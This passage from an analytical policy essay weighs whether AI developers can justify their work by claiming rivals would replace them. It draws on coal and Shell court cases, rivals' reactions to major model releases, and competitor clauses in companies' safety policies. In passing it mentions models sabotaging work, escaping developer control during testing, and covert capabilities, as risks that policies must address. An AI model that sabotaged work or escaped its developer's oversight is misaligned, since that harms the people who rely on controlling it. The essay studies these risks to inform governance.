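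The second finding depends on a distinction between producing fuel and reselling it. Shell sells much more oil and gas than it extracts, so it could have met the target by no longer reselling other producers' fuel, which another trader would then have handled. Milieudefensie, the environmental group that brought the case, had cited research on limits to production, but the judges thought this did not show what would happen if a company only reduced its sales. They also said that oil companies should consider climate effects when they invest in new fields. Milieudefensie appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court in February 2025.

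The distinction also matters in AI. A company that stops reselling access to another developer's model withholds very little, because customers can get the same model elsewhere. But a developer that decides not to train a more capable model withholds something that may not exist yet, like a company that leaves a new oil field undeveloped.

### What a company has to prove

When evidence about substitution is poor, the side with the burden of proof usually loses. Gloucester Resources and Waratah had to justify their mines and could not show that others would replace the coal. Milieudefensie had to show that the order it sought would reduce emissions, but it could not show that Shell's lost sales would go unreplaced. None of the three courts calculated a substitution rate. Under American law the challengers carried the burden, but they won against both agencies because the agencies had not adequately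 supported their most important assumptions.

Rocky Hill and Waratah do not show that the substitution rate for coal is near zero. A court that rejects an unproved discount in effect uses a rate of zero, just as the Bureau of Land Management used a rate of 100%, and economic research on oil suggests that the true rate usually lies between the two. Putting the burden of proof on the company is still reasonable because the company has most of the relevant information. In the Waratah case, objectors needed a subpoena to get some of the data behind Manley's analysis and never saw all of it. AI developers have a similar information advantage over outsiders.

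Courts also ask whether a company or agency has assumed that total demand is fixed. Both American agencies made this mistake, one about domestic demand for coal and the other about foreign demand for oil. Waratah instead relied on a demand forecast that Kingham thought was too high, and no expert had studied how substitution would work as demand fell. An AI developer would make a similar mistake if it assumed that customers would use just as much AI without its products, or that investors would put just as much money into its competitors.

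A third test is whether the company uses the same assumptions throughout. Waratah described its market in two ways, and the government's reasons for approving Whitehaven contradicted each other. An AI developer faces the same problem if it says that its models will speed up the search for new medicines but that rivals would have caused the same harm without it. It has to explain why those rivals would not have found the medicines too.

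Judges also wanted to know where the replacement would come from and what it would cost. The Tenth Circuit found "other mines" too vague, and Preston found "India and Indonesia" too speculative. By this standard, Anthropic's statement that powerful AI is "coming regardless" is also too vague. But Anthropic has only a few close rivals, so it could name its likely replacements more easily than Gloucester Resources could.

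### Where the comparison with AI fails

The legal comparison is limited partly because AI has no planning law. In the United States and the European Union, a developer does not need a permit to train a frontier model, so opponents have no official decision to challenge and nobody is required to compare the project with a "no action" alternative. Nobody has cross-examined an AI company on its claim that a rival would replace it. Hearings can expose mistakes that a company would not have found or published itself. Under questioning in the Waratah case, Manley admitted to errors that had inflated his estimate of the mine's profit margin from US$20.76 to US$35.42.

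AI models are also less uniform than coal. Buyers can compare coal by its energy, ash and moisture content, and companies such as Wood Mackenzie keep databases of mines, costs and planned production. Even so, Kingham found that too many variables interacted for her to estimate substitution with any certainty. An AI model may be better than its rival at programming and worse at biology, and both will probably be out of date within a year, so a court would find it much harder to estimate how far one replaces the other.

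The most serious difference is that AI risk has no agreed unit of harm. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, and warming rises almost in proportion to the amount in the atmosphere. Scientists can therefore calculate a carbon budget, the amount that people can still emit before warming passes a given limit. The Land Court of Queensland used a remaining budget of 320 billion tonnes for 1.5°C, of which Waratah's coal would have used about 0.5%. Both sides accepted that the coal would produce 1.58 billion tonnes of emissions, so the court still had a figure for the mine's gross contribution after the substitution claim failed. If a court rejected an AI developer's claim in the same way, it would have no agreed figure for the developer's gross risk.

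Finally, a new AI model may spur rivals to do more, whereas a new coal mine tends to lower the price of coal, which gives other mines a reason to produce less.

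## What rivals did after ChatGPT and DeepSeek-R1

If new AI models spur rivals on, those rivals should change their plans soon after a major release, and several have done so since 2022. But executives may exaggerate or deny a reaction, and a launch that looks like a response may have been planned months earlier. For each case we need to know what people said, what their companies did, and what the companies had already planned.

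### Google and Microsoft after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Within four months, Google, Microsoft and the Chinese search company Baidu had presented chatbots of their own.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | Google's management declares a "code red" |
| January 23, 2023 | Microsoft announces a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI |
| February 6 | Google announces its chatbot, Bard |
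| February 7 | Microsoft launches a new Bing search engine with a chatbot; Baidu announces Ernie Bot |
| March 14 | OpenAI releases GPT-4; Anthropic releases Claude |
| March 16 | Baidu demonstrates Ernie Bot |
| March 21 | Google opens Bard to users in the United States and Britain |

Google's reaction is the best documented. New York Times reporters Grant and Metz obtained an internal memo and an audio recording. They wrote that chief executive Sundar Pichai had upended the work of numerous groups, and that Google had reassigned teams from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to develop and release AI products. Tabahriti's *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback* reports that the founders also met executives to discuss AI strategy. The Decoder summarised later press reports that Google planned more than 20 AI products for 2023 and wanted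 generative AI in all its largest services within months.

The Trust and Safety transfers matter most for risk, because such teams normally look for ways a product could cause harm. In January 2023 the New York Times also reported that Google had created a fast-track review, the "Green Lane", to get ethics reviewers to approve AI products sooner. Neither report shows that a reviewer missed anything dangerous, and the transferred staff may have made the new products safer. But the two reports are rare evidence that a competitor's release changed how a company reviewed its products as well as when it launched them.

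Google could respond quickly because its own researchers had developed the technology underlying ChatGPT, and it had built a chatbot, LaMDA, before it was willing to release one. Grant and Metz gave commercial reasons for this reluctance. Advertising brought in more than 80% of Google's revenue, and people who get a direct answer have less reason to click on an advertisement. A chatbot that produced falsehoods or hate speech could also have damaged the brand. In an interview that OnMSFT summarised, Pichai said instead that Google's technology had needed to mature and that the company was "still being deliberate where we need to be".

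Most of Microsoft's moves originated before ChatGPT, although they too look like reactions to it. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and Fortune (2023) noted that it had courted the company for years. Jordi Ribas, who led engineering for Bing, wrote that OpenAI shared its next model with Microsoft in the summer of 2022. That model, GPT-4, finished training in August, three months before ChatGPT came out. Microsoft would probably have launched something similar in 2023 anyway, although ChatGPT's popularity may have affected the launch date and the size of the investment.

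Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, openly hoped to provoke Google. After the Bing launch, he told The Verge, "I want people to know that we made them dance" (Bove, 2023, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete*). *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (The Decoder, 2023) reports that he called his challenge "exuberance" later that year. Google had declared its code red weeks before the launch, so his boast does not prove that Microsoft sped Google up. But a company that tries to provoke a rival into acting cannot also assume that the rival's pace is independent of its own.

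Baidu had been developing language models under the Ernie name since 2019, so ChatGPT probably affected the timing of its chatbot, Ernie Bot, more than the research behind it. Even if ChatGPT hurried the announcement, Baidu still needed the Chinese government's approval before it could open the chatbot fully to the public, which it did on August 31, 2023.

Spending rose unevenly after ChatGPT's release. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI, more than doubled its data-centre revenue, from $4.3 billion in the quarter ending April 2023 to $10.3 billion in the next. Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised its capital spending only slightly at first, from $31.5 billion in 2022 to $32.3 billion in 2023, and then to $52.5 billion in 2024. GPT-4 and many other models had come out by then, so nobody can say how much of the 2024 increase was due to ChatGPT.

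### How close a substitute was

One argument that ChatGPT made little difference is that the research was public and other companies were close behind. Google had published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. Meta put Galactica, a language model for scientists, online two weeks before ChatGPT and withdrew it after three days of criticism. Anthropic had a working version of Claude but had chosen not to release it. On this view, another company would have released a popular chatbot within months.

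That is probably right about the technology, but the timing is less certain. Google announced LaMDA in May 2021 and 18 months later had still not turned it into a product for the general public. In the spring of 2023, Google would still have worried about its advertising and reputation. According to The Decoder, ChatGPT's success surprised even OpenAI and Microsoft. If companies did not foresee the demand, they had little reason to hurry to meet it.

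The answer also depends on what we remove from history. If OpenAI had not released ChatGPT but had changed nothing else, GPT-4 would probably have caused a similar stir in March 2023, so the chatbot may have brought the race forward by less than four months. If OpenAI had never existed, there would have been no GPT-4, and a similar release would have had to wait until Google changed its mind or another company took the risk. The replaceability argument is usually about whether a developer should exist or train a model at all, so it needs an estimate of the longer delay.

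### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, released R1 on January 20, 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in many written steps before answering. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and science tests. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1-preview, and let anyone download R1's weights.

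On January 27 Nvidia's shares fell 17%, losing about $589 billion of market value, which *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls the largest one-day loss in stock market history. DeepSeek had put the cost of training R1's base model at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Outside analysts questioned its cost claims, but investors worried that developers would need far fewer chips than expected.

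Investors were therefore betting that R1 would reduce spending on AI hardware. If they had been right, its release might have slowed the race in at least one way. Instead, Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the spring of 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Taboga attributes this to cheaper tokens leading people to use many more of them. That is plausible, but many American spending plans were made before the panic. Microsoft had announced $80 billion for data centres on January 3. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project, on January 21, and Meta announced a budget of up to $65 billion on January 24.

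In a post on the evening of the crash, Sam Altman called R1 impressive and promised, "we will pull up some releases" (reproduced in BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype*). Four days later OpenAI released a new reasoning model, o3-mini. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) describes this launch as a response to DeepSeek.

The dates suggest that R1 did not speed up the release of o3-mini. OpenAI had unveiled the model on December 20 and said it would arrive around the end of January. On January 17, three days before R1 came out, Altman wrote that it would ship in about "a couple of weeks", and it was released on January 31, exactly two weeks later. Altman's statement after the crash is good evidence that he wanted OpenAI to look quick, but the release of o3-mini is not evidence that the company sped up.

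R1 probably had more effect on prices and access. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1* reports that OpenAI cut its prices twice within days. OpenAI charged $4.40 per million output tokens for o3-mini, 63% less than for its predecessor but still twice DeepSeek's price. Altman announced on January 23 that free ChatGPT users would also get o3-mini. In February OpenAI began showing users more of the model's reasoning, as R1 already did.

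Altman also changed his position on open weights. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reports that he thought the company needed a new open-source strategy. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. This release is better evidence of a reaction to R1 than o3-mini is, because it reversed a policy of several years and OpenAI had announced no such plan before R1. It could also matter more for risk than a change of launch date, because users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and its developer cannot recall it.

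Some of DeepSeek's Chinese competitors had clearly planned their releases before R1 came out. Moonshot AI introduced a reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day as R1, and ByteDance updated its Doubao model two days later. Alibaba may have hurried to release Qwen2.5-Max, which came out on January 29, the first day of the Lunar New Year holiday. Baidu had long defended closed models, but in February it announced it would open-source the next version of Ernie.

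R1 was itself part of an earlier wave of imitation that followed OpenAI's preview of o1 in September 2024. Within about four months, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Google and Moonshot had all released reasoning models. Reasoning models would therefore have existed without R1, though they might have taken longer to appear without o1. R1 added a cheap, strong model that anyone could download. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) argues that this shortened any advantage the United States could gain by withholding such a model. In other words, the release raised the substitution rate for American developers that held back.

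Donald Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry, according to The Hill. His remark encouraged companies to go faster, while other governments tried to limit DeepSeek's reach. Australia banned its products from federal government systems in February 2025, and the Czech government imposed a similar restriction in July. By August 2026, Congress had not passed a bill to bar US federal agencies from using AI from foreign adversaries.

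### OpenAI's own code red

Google launched Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025, according to PPC Land, three years after ChatGPT had alarmed the company. The launch in turn alarmed OpenAI, where Altman declared a code red on December 1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) describes an internal memo in which he called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay other projects, including advertising and autonomous agents.

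According to Fortune (2025), Altman wrote in the same memo that a new reasoning model would come out the following week and had already beaten Gemini 3 in internal tests. OpenAI must therefore have nearly finished the model, GPT-5.2, before the code red. Briefly's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week* carried a report that OpenAI had planned to launch it later in December but moved the date forward because of competition. GPT-5.2 came out on December 11, so if the report is right, competition brought the release forward by at most 20 days.

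Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that GPT-5.2 was not a direct result of the code red (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). This is compatible with the leaked schedule, since Gemini 3 could have led OpenAI to release the model sooner even though it was not the reason OpenAI built it.

If OpenAI moved staff from agents to ChatGPT for the eight weeks that the code red was due to last, competition from Google may have slowed some of OpenAI's riskier work, which complicates the usual account of racing. An AI agent that carries out tasks by itself can do more damage than a faster or more pleasant chatbot. We do not know how many people moved, or whether the agents' release dates changed.

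Two weeks after the memo, Fortune (2025) published Altman's blunter description of his general approach: "You just don't let any competitor get oxygen." According to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*, he later said that Gemini 3, which had prompted OpenAI to rearrange its work, had hurt ChatGPT less than he had feared, and that he expected to end the code red in January.

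### Kimi K3

The closest parallel in 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on July 16. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, which means building websites and other user interfaces. Some thought the reaction was overhyped, including Max Weinbach, an analyst quoted in MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

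Taboga compared share prices around K3 and R1. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 1.5% both times, but the largest losses fell on different companies. After K3, Nvidia lost 4.6%, while K3's Chinese competitors Zhipu AI and MiniMax lost 35.1% and 17.1%. K3 cost much more to use than R1 had, so investors seem to have treated it as another strong competitor rather than as a sign that AI needed fewer chips. Taboga warns that his figures are not causal estimates. The period he measured for K3 also included company earnings reports, a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran.

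A few days after K3's launch, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook it on the Artificial Analysis index. Google also released new models. Anthropic could not have trained a frontier model in a few days, so K3 could have affected only the release date or final preparations. Some commentators think American companies hold back finished models until a competitor advances. Taboga finds the sequence consistent with this view but knows of no public evidence for it.

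If companies do keep such reserves, a rival's launch may change when the public gets a model but not when the developer first has its capabilities. Early release could increase the risk of misuse by customers. It would have less effect on the risk that a model escapes its developer's control during internal testing, because the developer would be running the model anyway.

American officials also reacted quickly. DW reported that Trump threatened to block access to Chinese models and that his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of sanctions over alleged theft of intellectual property. Moonshot temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. K3 showed that a rival could match most of the frontier's abilities, but Moonshot could not have taken over an American leader's customers immediately.

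### Telling a reaction from a coincidence

Leading developers now release models so often that one launch will frequently follow closely after another by chance. *The April 2026 frontier-model wave* (2026) counts eight flagship models between April 12 and April 30, from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Moonshot, xAI and others. Suppose a developer has four rivals, and each launches a notable model every two months, at random times. The chance that at least one launches within two weeks of the developer is about 65%, even if they ignore one another.

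A quick launch is therefore weak evidence of a reaction. A changed schedule, like the one reported for GPT-5.2, is stronger evidence because it gives some idea of what the company would otherwise have done. Reversing a policy or suddenly reassigning staff is also stronger evidence, because companies do these things less often than they launch models.

Researchers could try to measure rivals' reactions statistically. *Real Option AI* (2025) sets out a design for studying how often AI companies publish signals such as changelogs and safety write-ups. The design uses windows of two, three and six months on either side of an event and checks the results against random months without a release. It also controls for how active other frontier developers were in the same month, to rule out industry-wide pauses. Researchers could use a similar design to test whether a release by one company makes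 the others more active than usual. But with eight launches in 19 days, a two-month window around one of them would contain all the others, and there are only a few frontier developers to study.

Economists have had more success with share prices, which react within hours. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examines 29 model releases by leading developers and 36 by other companies. It sorts American companies by their shares' exposure to AI over the 13 weeks before each release, then compares the most and least exposed over up to five trading days afterward. The most exposed shares did better, and the effect was stronger for the leading developers' releases. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) uses a similar method to study how shares and government bonds move before and after open and closed model releases, starting 15 days before each one.

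These studies can show that investors treat a release as news about future profits, but they do not measure how fast other developers work. After R1, Nvidia's share price fell while its customers went on to buy more chips, so using the share price to measure acceleration would have given the wrong direction.

### Estimates of the speed-up

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, presents a mathematical model in which each developer gains from arriving first but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. In one illustration, three racing developers get through the takeoff, the period of very rapid AI progress, in 18 months. If they all followed a common rule on how much to devote to research, it would take 69 months.

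Gan then asks how much of the extra danger comes from the race to be first. If the race at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, removing the prize for winning closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and following the common rule. If the chance is 25%, it closes 69%. These shares depend on which cause Gan removes first, because the two causes reinforce each other. Averaged over both orders, the race to be first accounts for 65% of the gap in the first case and 44% in the second.

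In Gan's model, each developer races harder when there are more of them, provided that the industry's total hazard at a given level of effort does not depend on the number of developers. This result matters most for replaceability because it means a new entrant could raise the total risk even if it were as careful as everyone else. The model's figures are illustrations rather than measurements, and nobody has shown that real companies respond to competition this strongly.

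The model also implies that if every developer published its findings about capabilities at once, no one could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. DeepSeek's publication of R1 did not have this effect, but most of its competitors kept their own findings secret, so the case does not refute the model.

Estimates for real releases are mostly informed guesses. One estimate, based partly on interviews with people who had trained large language models, is that GPT-3's publication in 2020 brought forward similar work at Google and DeepMind by six months, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. Alignment researchers who argued online about ChatGPT soon after its launch also gave widely different estimates. One thought it had as much effect as $10 billion of extra investment and had brought AGI forward by 8 to 16 weeks. Another replied that $10 billion was only 2% to 5% of annual spending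 on AI and guessed one to four weeks.

They disagreed partly about replaceability. If another product would soon have revealed the same demand, ChatGPT brought $10 billion of investment forward by some months rather than creating it. A headline figure for investment after a launch includes money that would have arrived anyway, so an estimate of the acceleration effect should include how much money the launch brought forward and by how long.

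### From faster schedules to catastrophic risk

Suppose a developer's rivals together create 1.5 percentage points of catastrophic risk a year, and the developer's release brings all of that risk forward. Over a fixed period, a one-week shift adds about 0.03 points and a 16-week shift adds about 0.46. In the worked example for the formula, the developer lost its whole advantage over a worse replacement once its acceleration effect exceeded its safety benefits by 0.175 points a year. With these rivals, a net shift of six weeks each year would erase that advantage. The guesses about ChatGPT include shifts both shorter and longer than six weeks.

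Even this calculation assumes that launching a product a week sooner brings a dangerous system a week closer. Google put a chatbot into its search engine sooner, but that does not mean it trained its next frontier model sooner. However, early products bring in revenue and attract staff and investors, which can speed up later research. We cannot determine from the public record of launches which effect was larger.

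Developers may also test less when they are in a hurry. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that companies often cut planned safety evaluations short after a competitor announces a breakthrough, but it does not measure how often this happens. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given some testers only days to examine new models, while earlier testers had months. This is evidence of competitive pressure in general, but it does not link the shorter tests to any one rival's release or show how many dangerous flaws longer tests would have caught.

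Some effects of ChatGPT may have reduced risk. It showed politicians and the public what language models could do, and the call for a moratorium followed less than four months later. Without ChatGPT, people might have become alarmed only when companies had more powerful models. But if a similar product would have appeared within months anyway, the alarm would have been delayed only by that long.

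The strength of the reactions supports part of the replaceability argument. Google had the technology and staff to follow ChatGPT, and Anthropic had a model ready when K3 appeared, so rivals like these could probably replace much of what a single developer withheld. But the same episodes suggest that the rivals' pace isn't fixed. Google rearranged its work because of ChatGPT, and OpenAI did the same because of Gemini 3. A developer that cites its competitors' speed as a reason to continue has to ask how much of that speed is a response to its own releases.

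None of these cases shows what competitors do when a leader stops. Competitors might slow down because nobody is about to overtake them, or speed up to win the leader's former customers.

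## Safety policies that measure risk against competitors' models

Several frontier developers have written the replaceability argument into their safety policies. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that thirteen organisations had published a safety policy by October 2025. At least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models as a baseline for risk: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

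These policies mostly cover when a developer may weaken its safeguards, which is a narrower question than whether to build a model at all. Suppose a developer has promised certain safeguards for models above a given capability level, such as filters that block requests for help with biological weapons. If a rival then releases an equally capable model without the filters, the policy may let the developer weaken its own safeguards, because a terrorist could use the rival's model anyway.

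### From an emergency exception to a general clause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and said it would pause if it could not protect its models adequately. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that would keep the risks "below acceptable levels".

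The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy allowed an exception in an "extreme emergency". Anthropic's example was a "clearly bad actor" developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when AI could help to stop it. Anthropic might then loosen its own restrictions, but only in consultation with governments. An ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards would clearly not have fit this description.

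In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the exception with a much broader clause, which Williams and colleagues reprint. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. The stated reason was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If Anthropic did lower its safeguards, it would also acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

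The clause no longer required the rival to be malicious or Anthropic to consult a government before acting. It also assumed that Anthropic's contribution would be small, which was what the company needed to show. Because a rival only had to be close to a threshold, two developers approaching it at the same time could each have cited the other.

The clause was easy to miss. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle but was in a footnote. Many readers thought the promise to pause was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

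### Company plans and industry recommendations

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pause commitment. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had acted slowly, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. For biological weapons, its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But it could not show that the risk was high either, and by the time longer laboratory studies finished, more powerful models were available.

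Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) also contains a new form of the replaceability argument, that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the more careful companies could no longer do safety research. This is the "better us" version of the argument rather than the "no difference" version used in the 2024 clause, so Anthropic has to show that it is safer than its likely replacements.

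The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic had revised the details four times by July, but *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps this division. The table summarizes its four capability thresholds.

| What AI systems could do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all frontier developers |
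|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its current safeguards | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those safeguards to more uses, and advise governments on detection and response | Make the same argument for well-resourced groups, which would probably require much stronger security |
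| Sabotage important work in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Report on its models' abilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the overall risk | Make a strong argument that the models will not do this |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work, test alignment and publish externally reviewed reports | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, the company's own staff up to the chief executive, and the models themselves |

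For known weapons, Anthropic's own commitments are close to what it recommends for all developers, and it expects to meet that recommendation. The difference is largest for automated research, where Anthropic recommends that developers show their systems are safe even from the best-resourced attackers, but itself promises research, monitoring and reports. It expects to lead the industry in reducing risk but says it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of such advanced AI.

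### What Anthropic must disclose

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety policy requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. The report must acknowledge when a model poses significant risks "in absolute terms", even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' systems. Absolute risk here is close to gross risk, measured after Anthropic's safeguards have taken effect. This is better than reporting only a discounted figure, because readers can see the risk before subtracting what rivals would have done.

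Anthropic must disclose more if it judges that systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. It must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what the benefits of continuing are, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve a risk report. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, must also approve the report. These extra approvals make it harder for the two executives to accept an estimate of marginal risk because it is convenient. But the policy gives no test for deciding whether the role is major or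 only partial.

The required analysis also omits much of what determines a developer's counterfactual contribution. In the earlier formula's terms, Anthropic has to provide evidence on how dangerous its rivals are compared with itself (*m*) and on the benefits of its work (*b*), but it does not have to estimate how much rivals would supply if it stopped (*s*) or how far its own releases speed them up (*a*). The policy defines marginal risk analysis by reference to risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", which treats the rivals' risk as fixed.

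Anthropic's chief executive does not think the risk from competitors' models is entirely fixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that a leading company can lead others to adopt better safety practices, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He still believes that a company run as Anthropic was meant to be could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist. A developer could meet every requirement for marginal risk analysis in its risk report without testing that belief.

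### Three commitments tied to competitors

In an appendix to the policy, Anthropic makes three commitments that depend on its competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. A model would cross this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold met if AI progress had doubled in speed, or if it expected this to happen, provided that automation was plausibly responsible for much of the increase and further acceleration was likely.

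The first commitment applies if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or is about to develop one, can make such an argument. Anthropic will then reduce risk overall at least as much as those competitors do, and delay its own work until it can.

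The third is broader but weaker. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

In the most likely situation, neither of the first two commitments would require a delay. The leading developers' models are about a month apart in capability, so Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence that nobody else is close. The second commitment lapses if even one competitor near the threshold is careless, or so secretive that Anthropic cannot tell whether it is careful. If every developer adopted the second commitment alone, they might all wait for one another to become safe first.

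Both commitments also require evidence about competitors before the stricter standard applies. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not keep up, but now starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Missing evidence about rivals therefore counts in favour of going ahead, whereas in the coal cases missing evidence counted against the mine, because courts made companies prove that others would replace their coal.

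Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, argued that a company can learn little about its rivals' safeguards, and even less about models they use only internally. If Anthropic promised to pause unless it had proof that its rivals were careful, he said, it might be forced into a very costly pause that nobody thought useful. He expected the competitor commitments, as written, to do little good or harm.

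Once Anthropic has a model that meets the research threshold, or is about to, it will have to judge whether its competitors are close behind. That may happen soon. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. A document dated the previous day had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain.

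Anthropic may also pause when none of these conditions applies, which it made explicit in version 3.1 in April (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on November 30 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The appendix didn't clearly require a step this strong. However, pausing general release doesn't by itself stop a company from training models or using them internally, and Amodei still considered a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable.

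### How the other companies word it

OpenAI introduced its own clause in April 2025, in the second version of its Preparedness Framework. The clause allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with "high" or "critical" capability, the framework's two levels of concern, without comparable protections. Under the conditions quoted by Williams and colleagues, OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

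These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2024 clause, which did not require Anthropic to stay ahead of the careless rival. If two companies both followed OpenAI's rule, neither could have weaker safeguards than the other, but a third company's weak safeguards could still allow both to weaken theirs. If OpenAI's filters stopped 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's stopped only 50%, OpenAI could meet the requirement to stay ahead by stopping 51%. How far it could weaken its filters would then depend on what it considers a "meaningful" increase in overall risk, which the clause does not define.

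The other four companies give less detail. The table shows their policies as of October 2025.

| Company | Date of policy | Role of other developers' models |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | It may adjust security if its model's abilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security |
| Meta | February 2025 | A model is "critical" only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario |
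| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considers how much a model adds to other available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | It considers how much a model adds to public research and "existing tools", which might include other models |

In February 2025, Google DeepMind added a line to its safety framework, first published in 2024, saying that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed the line in September but kept the reasoning, writing that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry applies them. This is true of protection against theft, because if five companies protect equally dangerous models and a sixth does not, a thief will target the sixth.

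Meta's rule is the most permissive in principle, because a model counts as critical only if the catastrophe would not happen without "this particular model". Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models in the same week, and either would be enough for an attacker. If both companies used Meta's rule, neither would classify its model as critical, because the attacker could use the other company's model instead. This is the same problem as Parfit's two gunmen, and it becomes more common as more companies reach the frontier together. Meta does not explain in detail how it applies the rule, so its staff may interpret it more strictly.

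Microsoft's baseline rises whenever someone releases a better open-weight model, so a model that added a great deal to the available tools in 2025 might add little in 2026, although it would be no less dangerous. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy avoids this problem in its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The threshold depends on whether a model could replace experts whom a team would otherwise need. The policy's example of a baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, which competitors' later releases can't change.

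Examples of a company lowering its safeguards under one of these clauses are hard to find. Anthropic rewrote its policy before it used the 2024 version. In July 2026 it wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen". The core argument about misaligned models in Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* consists of eight claims about the company's own models, safeguards and analysis, such as that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The headings of these claims do not mention competitors.

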